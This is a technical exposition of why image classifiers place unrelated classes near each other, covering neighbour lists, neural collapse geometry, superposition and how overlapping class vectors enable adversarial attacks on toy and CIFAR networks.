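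Clustering the classes first removes some bridges, but if a class's true nearest neighbour falls in a different cluster, the tree links the class to the best candidate in its own. This could be why the robin and the stage are linked. The stage ended up in a cluster made up mostly of birds, even though mini-ImageNet contains theatre curtains and electric guitars, which seem much more obvious neighbours. The published graph doesn't show whether this happened, because it colours each link by its similarity relative to the rest of the graph and does not give the cosine. Clustering also does not reliably raise the depth. Filus and colleagues recommend the Affinity Propagation algorithm, but in their results it raised the depth for four networks and lowered it for the other four.

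Unrelated classes also become neighbours partly because mini-ImageNet has so few classes. The bolete is its only fungus and the rock beauty is its only fish, so the nearest neighbour of each has to be something else. The full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes includes the agaric, the stinkhorn and several other fungi. In that set, the reef might still be fairly close to the bolete, but it would probably not be the nearest class.

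### Plain lists of neighbours

An alternative to the tree is to list, for each class, the classes with the highest cosines to it. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, did this for 42 networks trained on all 1,000 classes. Such a list has no bridges, and it ranks the neighbours. Some class always comes first, however distant it is, so the list is best read together with the cosines.

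Filus and Domańska list the five nearest neighbours of four classes (tiger shark, ski, sleeping bag and alp) in five networks. All 20 of the first neighbours make sense. The nearest class to the tiger shark is another shark, to the ski always the snowmobile, to the sleeping bag a mountain tent or a quilt, and to the alp the valley. Lower-ranked neighbours include classes that are associated with each other but not alike, such as tiger shark and scuba diver. Filus and Domańska single out two neighbours as unrelated, a chain saw for the ski and a pencil box for the sleeping bag. Both rank fifth in MobileViT-S, a small network designed for phones.

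By WordNet similarity, the classes nearest to ski are lighter, pick, remote control, oil filter and pier. The networks' lists are better by ordinary standards, which helps explain why the rank correlation between cosines and WordNet similarity was only 0.08 to 0.38 over all pairs of classes.

Four classes are too few to estimate how often the nearest neighbour is unrelated, and nobody appears to have published a count for current models. Filus and Domańska checked the 50 class pairs with the highest cosines in their networks by hand, but unrelated neighbours are probably least likely among those pairs. It would take little work to list the nearest neighbour of each of the 1,000 classes and ask a few people whether the two are related, with "the same kind of thing" and "found together" as separate answers.

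The closest thing to an estimate is a remark in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020), which used a method named DeepFool to attack GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. This nearly always swaps the network's first and second choices, so the attack is a convenient way to find out what the second choice was.

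Usually the two labels were similar in both looks and meaning. Two of the examples were exceptions, with Wu-Palmer similarities of 0.35 and 0.46. The second pair was brain coral and jackfruit, which have similar surface patterns. Mopuri and colleagues describe such cases as "not very common" but do not give a number. Half of all pairs of ImageNet classes score above 0.4, so brain coral and jackfruit are a fairly ordinary pair by this WordNet-based measure.

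The cosines between the class vectors were 0.17 and 0.23, which are high for this network, where 95% of pairs are below 0.1. Even the larger one corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, which is close to a right angle, so unrelated classes can be neighbours only in the sense that nearly all the others are further away.

Mopuri and colleagues also found two pairs in which the setting seemed to matter more than the object. Yurts and alps (cosine 0.14) both appear in open landscapes under the sky, although some yurts are also shaped somewhat like mountains. Eggnog and mixing bowl had a cosine of 0.25, and nearly every photograph of eggnog includes something like a bowl.

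### How shared evidence pulls class vectors together

Co-occurrence, background, colour and texture sound like four different causes, but they all act on the class vectors in the same way. In one step of plain gradient descent on the usual loss, the vector of class c changes by

Δw_c = η Σ_i (y_ic − p_ic) h_i

Here η is the step size, h_i is the representation of image i, and p_ic is the probability that the network gives to class c for that image. y_ic is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 if it does not. Images of class c therefore pull the class's vector towards their representations, while images of other classes push it away from theirs in proportion to p_ic.

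Suppose one of the numbers in h is high for images with blue water. Training on reef images raises the matching number in the reef's vector, and training on rock beauty images raises it in the rock beauty's. Images of each class also lower it in the other's vector, because the network confuses the two at first. But blue water helps to separate both classes from nearly all the others, so the number can end up high in both vectors.

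Suppose three numbers in h stand for blue water, fish and coral, and the class vectors are (3, 2, −1) for rock beauty and (3, −1, 2) for coral reef. Their cosine is 5/14, or about 0.36. Without the blue-water number, it would be −0.80. The network can still tell the two classes apart, because the difference between the vectors is (0, 3, −3), in which blue water cancels out.

The cosine would be the same whether the first number stood for green skin, a clumped shape or a patch of sky. So we can tell from the class vectors alone that two classes share some evidence, but not what that evidence is.

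The similarity between classes also changes during training. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six networks through 400 passes over mini-ImageNet. For each class, they tracked the average cosine similarity to the most similar 5% of the other classes. It peaked after about 15 passes in convolutional networks and about 40 in transformers, and then fell. The average for the least similar 5% fell and then rose. Late in training, therefore, related classes move apart, unrelated classes stop moving away from each other, and the angles in both groups drift towards 90 degrees.

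The match with WordNet also peaked early, after roughly 25 passes, then fell slightly. Filus and Żarski suggest that the networks may be picking up relations that WordNet leaves out, such as a fish living on a reef, or may be pushing similar classes apart to avoid confusing them. In the second case, unrelated classes could become neighbours without any new link between them. Once two breeds of dog have moved apart, a pair that shares only a background can rank as close with a smaller cosine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

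### Testing a cause by changing it

A better way to test a suspected cue is to add or remove it and see whether the network's answer changes. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this with a baseball in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They had used a million of GoogLeNet's internal responses to ImageNet photographs to make a visual map of the patterns it responds to. When they compared the patterns that count towards "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball.

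Researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark" when the baseball was small and to "baseball" when it was larger. The whale and the shark are ordinary neighbours, since both are large sea animals. The connection between the shark and the baseball is strange because they share one visual pattern and almost nothing else.

Carter and colleagues repeated the test with ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time with the best size and corner for each photograph. They stress that many pairs of classes have no such patch and that they tested only one network. Still, this is stronger evidence than a set of supporting photographs, because they predicted the effect from the map and then produced it.

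*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) intervenes inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which break its internal state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand and looked for ones that a classifier should not be using, such as graffiti as evidence for "freight car". Removing that feature made the classifier rely less on graffiti.

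The same approach works for whole settings. *Context is All You Need* (2026) used six to eight photographs of a setting, such as a farm or a beach, to derive a direction for that setting in the network's representation. When the network misclassified a photograph of a cow on a beach, adding the farm direction could correct the answer, and also subtracting the beach direction made the correction more reliable. Adding a city direction did not help, even with the beach direction subtracted. The setting evidently affects the answer, as it did when Bersch and colleagues moved objects onto other backgrounds.

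In *SpurLens* (2025), misleading cues affected classification accuracy overall, but the size of the effect varied widely from class to class. The study trained simple classifiers for 15 ImageNet classes on representations from the image-processing part of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. It then compared the classifiers' accuracy on the photographs with the strongest misleading cues and those with the weakest.

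Two classes that often share a background will not always become neighbours, because some networks may not pick up that cue at all. Waterbirds is a standard test set in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested three models on it, a vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP. None of them seemed to pick up the link between bird and background. The paper could not explain why and dropped the test.

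These interventions all measure how a cue affects the network's answers, not how it affects the angle between two class vectors. To show that fish and reefs are neighbours because they appear together, someone would have to retrain the network on reefs without fish and fish without reefs, then check whether the two vectors had moved apart. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the named pairs.

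## Whether a shortage of dimensions forces unrelated classes together

Shared evidence can explain why one particular pair of classes ends up side by side. A more general explanation does not depend on what the photographs show. ResNet-18 has to separate the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a representation of only 512 numbers, so perhaps it simply runs out of room. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The network has more classes than dimensions.
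2. Its class vectors therefore cannot all be equally far apart.
3. Some pairs of classes must therefore be close.
4. Most pairs of classes are unrelated, so some of the close pairs will be unrelated too.

A shortage of dimensions is a weak explanation for why unrelated classes lie close together. A network with many more classes than dimensions can't keep all pairs equally far apart, but many networks have more dimensions than classes. Even ResNet-18, which has fewer dimensions than ImageNet has classes, has enough room to keep every pair of those classes at a right angle or wider.

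### The arrangement without neighbours

Suppose that K class vectors all have length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine, c. The squared length of their sum is then K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(K − 1).

At this limit, the vectors add up to zero and form the simplex arrangement. The vectors for two classes point in opposite directions, those for three point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart, and those for four point to the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, the angle is 90.06 degrees.

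Because the vectors add up to zero, any K − 1 of them determine the last one, so the arrangement occupies K − 1 dimensions. It fits into d dimensions if K is at most d + 1. If K is larger, K different directions cannot all be the same angle apart.

Papyan and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge late in training, once accuracy on the training images had passed 99.6% for ImageNet and 99.9% for six smaller datasets. Neural collapse also involves two changes beyond those in the class means and class vectors. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean, and the network's answer increasingly matches the class with the nearest mean.

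After complete collapse, the angles between classes would not reflect what the classes mean, and no two classes would be easier to confuse than any other two, as Papyan and colleagues point out. A class can have near neighbours, related or unrelated, only if the network has not fully collapsed or has too few dimensions to do so.

### Networks with room to spare

ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, twice as many as it needs to arrange the ImageNet classes in a simplex. The networks in which researchers found odd neighbours also had enough dimensions. The EfficientNetV2 that linked bolete to coral reef has 1,280 dimensions in its standard form, for the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet. MaxViT, which linked the robin to the stage, has at least 512. GoogLeNet, which placed brain coral and jackfruit about 77 degrees apart, has 1,024 dimensions for 1,000 classes.

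All three networks had enough dimensions to place every class equally far from every other, so something other than a lack of dimensions must have brought these pairs together.

### Right angles for twice as many classes

ResNet-18 has too few dimensions for a simplex arrangement of 1,000 classes, which needs 999, but this shortage does not force any classes close together. Its 512 dimensions allow 512 perpendicular axes, and putting one class at each end of every axis makes room for 1,024 classes, 24 more than ImageNet has. Two classes on the same axis point in opposite directions, and any other two are exactly 90 degrees apart.

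With barely half the dimensions needed for the simplex arrangement, the closest pairs are 90 degrees apart instead of 90.06.

Rankin's bound, an old result in geometry, sets the limit for this construction. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks. In d dimensions, the smallest angle between any two classes cannot exceed 90 degrees if there are d + 2 or more classes. It can equal 90 degrees with at most 2d classes, but with more than 2d, at least one pair must be less than 90 degrees apart.

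Even if a network has room for such an arrangement, another could give a lower loss. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out which arrangement gives the lowest loss when the simplex doesn't fit. They used an idealised model in which each image's representation can be any vector of length 1, ignoring any limits on what the earlier layers can produce. The class vectors also have length 1, and a constant called the temperature divides the scores before softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss comes to depend only on the image whose correct class outscores the highest-scoring wrong class by the smallest margin.

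The best class vectors in this limit form what Jiang and colleagues name a softmax code. For each class, they measure the distance from its vector to the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all weighted averages of the other class vectors. The smallest of these distances is

ρ = min_k dist(w_k, conv{w_j : j ≠ k}),

and a softmax code is an arrangement that makes ρ as large as possible. The definition compares each class with all the others together because an image has to score higher for its own class than for every rival at once.

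When the simplex arrangement fits, it is the softmax code, and ρ = K/(K − 1), or about 1.001 for K = 1,000 classes. Between d + 2 and 2d classes, the best possible ρ is exactly 1. ResNet-18 falls in this range with 1,000 classes, so its lack of dimensions lowers the best possible ρ by 0.1%.

Alcala and colleagues then proved that in this range the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements with no angle below 90 degrees. So in the idealised model, a lack of dimensions doesn't explain why ResNet-18 would put two ImageNet classes at, say, 80 degrees, because that would make the worst case worse.

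They also found which of these arrangements has the lowest loss when the temperature is not zero. Applying their result to 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions gives 487 pairs of exactly opposite classes and one simplex of 26 classes at low temperatures. At high temperatures, it gives 464 opposite pairs and 24 groups of three. In both cases, each class is at right angles to nearly all the others, and the few exceptions are further away.

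Trained networks don't look much like this. They have biases and vectors of unequal length, and they often use far fewer dimensions than they have. The calculation shows only that having 512 dimensions does not by itself force classes to lie close together.

### Where crowding is real

No general description of the softmax codes exists for more than 2d classes, but Jiang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on ρ. They conclude that the number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows roughly as log(K²/ρ), so going from a thousand classes to a million only about doubles it. In 512 dimensions, their lower bound guarantees a separation of at least 0.48 for 1,000 classes and 0.47 for a million. The bound is loose, since the true value for 1,000 classes is 1, but it barely falls as classes are added. Face recognition systems rely on this because they may have to tell millions of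 people apart using a few hundred numbers to represent each person.

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with fewer and fewer dimensions in the representation. Accuracy fell slowly, and its curve closely followed the curve for the best possible separation.

A simple average shows how crowded a network has to be. When there are more classes than dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs of classes is at least

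(K − d) / (d(K − 1)).

The square root of this number is the Welch bound, the smallest possible "typical" cosine, ignoring sign. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) use it in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* to relate the number of classes to the number of dimensions.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Dimensions | Does a simplex fit? | Can all angles be 90° or more? | Typical cosine, at least |
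|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2, mini-ImageNet | 100 | 1,280 | yes | yes | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,024 | yes | yes | 0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | no | yes | 0.03 |
| Base-size vision transformer, ImageNet-21K | 21,841 | 768 | no | no | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 cut to ten dimensions, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | no | no | 0.30 |

For ResNet-18, the opposite pairs alone can account for the 0.03. With 21,841 classes in 768 dimensions, some angles must be below 90 degrees, but only slightly. If the class vectors were drawn at random, the closest of the 239 million pairs would probably be about 78 degrees apart, and a careful arrangement can keep every pair at least that far apart. GoogLeNet's brain coral and jackfruit are slightly closer than that, although no shortage of dimensions forces them together.

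The network in the last row is different because Jiang and colleagues built it specifically to study the case of too many classes. It has 100 classes in ten dimensions, where at most 20 can be arranged so that no two have a positive cosine. The cosines can't be mostly large and negative, because their average over all pairs can't fall below −0.01. Since their typical size is 0.30, many must be clearly positive. At low temperatures, the trained network approached the best separation that ten dimensions allow, so its close pairs were unavoidable.

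A shortage of dimensions can therefore force unrelated classes together in some networks, but the effect is large only when a network has many times more classes than dimensions. Standard ImageNet classifiers have far fewer classes than that.

### Which classes end up side by side

Even in a crowded network, geometry determines only that some classes are close, not which ones. In the idealised model, swapping the positions of "cat" and "truck", and moving each class's images along with its vector, leaves the loss exactly the same. Jiang and colleagues call the choice of which class takes which position the assignment problem. It does not arise in a simplex arrangement, where every position has the same relation to every other.

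To see how training resolves this, they trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional representation on four classes (automobile, cat, dog and truck) from CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The best arrangement of four vectors in a plane is a cross, where each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class directly opposite. There are only three different ways to assign the classes, depending on which one is opposite the cat.

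Jiang and colleagues trained the network five times, and each time the class vector for cats ended up beside the one for dogs. They then fixed the class vectors in each of the three assignments in turn and trained the rest of the network. With cats opposite dogs, the network classified 89.95% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cat is beside the dog in two of the three assignments. Random choice would put them together five times out of five about 13% of the time. The accuracies are better evidence. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the network classified 78 to 87 fewer of the 4,000 images correctly when cat and dog were separated. That difference is more than one would expect from the choice of test images alone, but with only one accuracy for each assignment, we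 can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

The two better assignments both put the cat beside the dog and the automobile beside the truck. They differ only in which vehicle is next to the cat, and their scores differ by nine images. Separating two similar classes does some harm. But in a plane, each animal must have at least one vehicle as a neighbour, and the network seems to do about equally well with either. If the same holds in larger networks, small chance differences in training could decide many of the unrelated neighbours.

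Gao and colleagues had suggested nearly the same example, with a fire truck instead of the truck, and tested swaps on a larger scale. They used CIFAR-10 in six dimensions and CIFAR-100 in 64, with three convolutional networks for each. They computed an arrangement of class vectors that minimizes the largest cosine between any two, then made ten versions of it by shuffling which class got which vector. For each version, they fixed the class vectors and trained the network from the same random starting point.

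The shuffles made no real difference to performance on the training images. For one network on CIFAR-10, all ten versions reached 100% accuracy and a loss of 0.0018 or 0.0019. On test images, the gap between the best and worst versions was 0.49 to 0.71 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.84 to 1.38 for CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues argue that a poor assignment disrupts the relations in meaning between classes, which makes the network worse on new images.

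A control experiment by Gao and colleagues makes this doubtful. They also made versions by rotating the whole arrangement, which leaves every angle, and so every neighbour, unchanged. Test accuracy still varied by 0.63 to 1.73 points, and in five of the six comparisons the rotations produced a larger gap than the shuffles. Gao and colleagues did not expect this and leave it unexplained, but it shows that accuracy can vary by about one point without any change of neighbours.

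The shuffles may also have disrupted little. Ten classes in six dimensions and 100 in 64 are both below the limit of 2d classes in d dimensions, so the best arrangements place no two classes less than 90 degrees apart. Shuffling such an arrangement mostly changes which classes are opposite each other. A test with 100 classes in ten dimensions would be more informative, because a class could then be placed close to the wrong neighbour.

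Gao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the effect of shuffling. Its guarantee on accuracy depends on how varied the images of each class are and how near the closest other class is. The guarantee is stronger when classes with more varied images have more room, but it doesn't depend on whether similar classes, such as cats and dogs, are next to each other.

Cats probably end up next to dogs because a real network's representations are constrained by the images it is given. Photographs of cats and dogs share fur, faces and living rooms, so the earlier layers tend to represent them similarly. Putting the two classes on neighbouring arms of the cross then requires less rearrangement than putting them on opposite arms. Shared texture or background would have the same effect on a bolete and a reef. A shortage of dimensions could bring such a pair closer together than it would otherwise be,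 but the images would still determine which classes ended up close.

### How the labels shape the arrangement

The discussion so far has assumed that labels contain no information about which classes are similar. This is true in standard training, where an image's label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) examines what happens to the collapsed arrangement when this changes. Its model is again idealised, with freely chosen representations and at least as many dimensions as classes. It uses squared error, the squared difference between the network's output and the label, instead of the usual softmax loss.

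With standard labels and equal numbers of images per class, the result depends on the last layer's bias. If training penalises a large bias only weakly or not at all, the class means form a simplex arrangement. As the penalty grows beyond a threshold, they move gradually towards right angles. The cosine between any two class means is

−β/(K − β),

where β falls from 1 towards 0 as the penalty increases. For four classes, the angle shrinks from 109 to 90 degrees. For 1,000 classes, the change is again less than a tenth of a degree.

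The two arrangements differ only in where the origin is placed, since subtracting the overall mean from class means at right angles always produces a simplex. In both, every pair of classes is the same distance apart, so no class has a near neighbour.

Other labels can change more than the origin. Massion and colleagues prove that for any choice of labels with balanced classes, the images of a class still collapse to a single point. But rotating all the labels together changes the last layer's weights accordingly and leaves the class means where they were, so the two no longer line up. The weights then match the means only after a suitable rotation or reflection. In such a network, using the weights to tell which classes are neighbours would mislead us about where the images lie.

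Massion and colleagues also conjecture that, with balanced classes, the class means form a simplex or a shifted simplex only if the labels do too. Standard labels have this structure, and so do smoothed labels, which give the correct class a little less than 1 and divide the remainder among the others. Labels that overlap more for cat and dog than for cat and truck lack this structure. If the conjecture is right, a network trained on such labels would keep some unequal distances between classes even after complete collapse and with more dimensions than it needs.

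### How close real networks come to collapse

Most image networks have plain labels and enough dimensions to keep every pair of classes at least 90 degrees apart. Some of their classes still lie close together, apparently because neural collapse is incomplete.

In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary training falls short of a simplex arrangement. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and calculated the effective rank of the class means, which estimates how many dimensions the means spread across. For a simplex arrangement of K classes, the effective rank is K − 1. The class means reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100, where the network's class vectors reached 89.7.

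The means of the 100 classes are therefore spread unevenly, with large differences along some directions and small ones along others. One would expect this if broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, were far apart and the classes within them closer together. However, the effective rank can't show which classes are close. Given the gap between 57.1 and 89.7, a list of neighbours based on class means could also show much stronger groupings than one based on class vectors from the same network.

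Koromilas and colleagues trace the shortfall to the usual loss. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores without changing any angles. In the earlier three-class example, doubling all the scores raises the probability of "mushroom" from 88% to 98%. The standard penalty on large weights does not prevent this, because the network can shrink its class vectors and lengthen its representations by the same factor.

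To remedy this, they fix both lengths at 1 so that only angles matter. They also compare each class vector with all the images in a training batch, whereas the usual loss compares each image with all the class vectors. Two versions of this loss raised the effective rank of the class means on CIFAR-100 to 99.0, the full value for a simplex.

Removing nearly all the differences in distance between classes did not make the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.9% with one version and 73.6% with the other. On the full ImageNet, with ResNet-50, it rose from 75.4% to 76.7% and 76.5%. The second version also did better when the researchers reused its representation for eight other tasks, averaging 70.7% against 67.0%. A network evidently doesn't need its classes to have near neighbours to recognise them. Koromilas and colleagues do mention a possible drawback, which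 is that other researchers have argued that collapsed representations make it harder to distinguish finer subclasses later.

The angles between class means can look nearly equal even without full collapse. In *The Sign Code* (2026), the class means of very wide networks had almost exactly the angles of a simplex arrangement, although the images of each class were still widely scattered around their mean. But a few pairs of classes can still be close when the angles look nearly equal overall. The 1,000 ImageNet classes form 499,500 pairs, so if every class had one close neighbour, at most 0.2% of the pairs would be close.

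Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for the largest pretrained models. There are reasons to expect these models to be far from collapse, since they are often trained on very uneven classes and most images appear only a few times in training. The earlier finding by Méndez and colleagues fits this expectation, because class vectors and averaged representations occupied clearly distinct regions in such models. But that finding concerns how the vectors line up with the averages, so it is only weak evidence about how equal the angles between the classes are.

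## How overlapping directions link unrelated classes

When two class vectors are not at right angles, evidence for one class changes the score of the other. Researchers call this effect interference. An attacker could exploit it, for example by adding evidence for garbage trucks to help make a network classify a photograph of a mushroom as a coral reef. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference is one reason adversarial examples exist, building on an earlier account of why directions in a network overlap.

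### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents as a direction, such as a curve or a dog's snout. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then recover the list:

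h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If every feature is active most of the time, a network with m dimensions represents the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest. If features are rarely active, it represents more than m of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Each feature is 72 degrees from two others (a cosine of 0.31) and 144 degrees from the remaining two (−0.81). An active feature therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 times its own value at each of the two nearer features. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones.

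In general, suppose that h is a sum of feature directions v_i of length 1, each multiplied by its activity a_i. Reading off feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs nearly all the a_i are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can move many of them slightly away from zero at once, choosing the signs so that all the terms push the sum in the same direction. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 300 others. Ignoring the ReLU and the bias, the best attack moves that feature's reading twice as far as an equally large change to the feature alone.

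Elhage and colleagues tested networks with attacks one tenth as large as the average input. As superposition set in, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks superposition explains.

### Which features overlap

When these small networks have room, they give features that often occur together directions at right angles, so that the features do not interfere with each other. With less room, they put the directions as close together as possible, because falsely detecting a feature does less harm when it is probably present anyway. With even less room, they merge the features into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

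In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the second case with real text. They trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. With only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. "December" was near "Christmas", so the presence of one helped the network recover the other. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. A network that uses the correlations between words can have much smaller weights than one that filters out interference, which needs a vector of about length 1 for every word.

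This interference is helpful, and it resembles the earlier account of the coral reef and the rock beauty, in which shared blue water pulled two class vectors together. The comparison is limited because a passage can contain both "December" and "Christmas", but an ImageNet photograph has only one label. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the relevant correlations in image classifiers are between the images' representations, and that these correlations make some classes easy to confuse.

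### The most effective change to an input

Stevinson and colleagues apply superposition to a classifier by treating each class as a feature and its class vector as the feature's direction. Their definition requires more features than dimensions, so the ImageNet class vectors are in superposition in ResNet-18 but not in ResNet-50. Interference only requires the vectors to overlap, which can happen in either network.

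Suppose first that the whole network is linear, so that h = W_e x for some matrix W_e. An attacker who adds a change δ to the input wants to raise the score of class k relative to class j. The gap between the two scores changes by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = [W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)] · δ.

The vector in square brackets does not depend on δ. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest, for a given length of δ, when δ points in the same direction as that vector. The best attack of length ε is therefore

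δ = ε g / ‖g‖, with g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each input number changes in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j), where v_i is the direction along which that number enters the representation.

Take three classes in two dimensions, with class vectors (0, 1) for mushroom, (1, 0) for reef and (0.71, −0.71) for truck. Let the input consist of three numbers, one amount of evidence per class, each entering h along the vector of its own class. To turn "mushroom" into "reef", the attacker needs the difference (1, −1). Its inner products with the three class vectors are −1 for mushroom, 1 for reef and 1.41 for truck, so the largest change goes to the truck evidence. An attack of length 0.08 has this effect:

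| | Mushroom | Reef | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Evidence after | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Score before | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Score after | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The input still contains more evidence for a mushroom than for a reef, but the network now answers "reef".

The vectors for mushroom and reef are at right angles here, so the two classes are not close. The attack works because the truck's vector leans towards the reef's and away from the mushroom's. If the truck's vector were (0.71, 0.71), truck evidence would raise both scores equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine an attack. In three dimensions, the truck's vector could be at right angles to both others. Each score would then equal the evidence for its class, and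 the network could never be wrong.

### Experiments with known evidence

Stevinson and colleagues first experimented with a task of this kind. The input contains several numbers for each of k classes, most of them zero, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes k scores, reaching an accuracy above 95%. The correct answer can be recalculated after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

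Successful PGD attacks on these networks closely followed the formula. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a cosine of about 0. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the network's output made almost no difference. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradients also followed the formula, though less closely, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

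Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear classifier, including one whose class vectors are all at right angles, so a good attack on a linear network should match it with or without superposition. The evidence that superposition is the cause comes from the experiments that changed the overlaps.

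The most direct of these gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network then learned class vectors at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. As in the three-dimensional version of the mushroom example, the scores follow the evidence, so a change that alters the network's answer also alters the correct answer.

The researchers also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. In two dimensions, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. In five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with 20. Both series dropped most steeply just after the number of classes passed twice the number of dimensions. Beyond that point, some angles between class directions must be smaller than 90 degrees. More classes also mean more possible wrong answers, so crowding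 may not account for the whole decline.

A third experiment kept one class vector at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

### Why an attack can work on a second network

Adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, which would be surprising if each network arranged its classes in its own way. The formula suggests this should happen when the second network's arrangement is a rotated copy of the first, because the rotation cancels out of W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) and both networks have the same best attacks.

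Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which classes had evidence in the same input. The classes were independent in one version, came in pairs that were active together in another, and formed a ring in the third, where each class was often active together with its neighbours. They trained ten networks on each version from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

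| Which classes are active together | Similarity between two networks' arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours on a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity is the correlation between the two networks' tables of cosines, calculated here for six classes in two dimensions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlations were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

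The training data can therefore determine which classes are neighbours. If they do, every network trained on them has the same neighbouring classes and the same weak points. Otherwise, which classes overlap is a matter of chance and differs between networks.

### From a truck to a car

For their tests on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used ResNet-50 on STL-10, which has ten classes but few labelled images. Just before the last layer, they inserted a bottleneck that compresses the representation to m dimensions, where m ranged from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number.

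One attack on a truck made the network answer "car". It also pushed down the score for horse and pushed up the score for ship, although neither class was involved in the attacker's aim. The class vectors predict such side effects. If the attack moves h along w_t − w_s, from source class s towards target class t, the score of any other class c changes in proportion to

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s).

Classes that lie closer to the target than to the source go up, and the others go down.

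For each attack, the researchers compared these predictions with how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's score, calculated from the gradients. They left out the source and target classes, since their scores have to move in the right direction for the attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The correlation also fell with more dimensions on STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and on both CIFAR sets with ResNet-50 and a third type of network.

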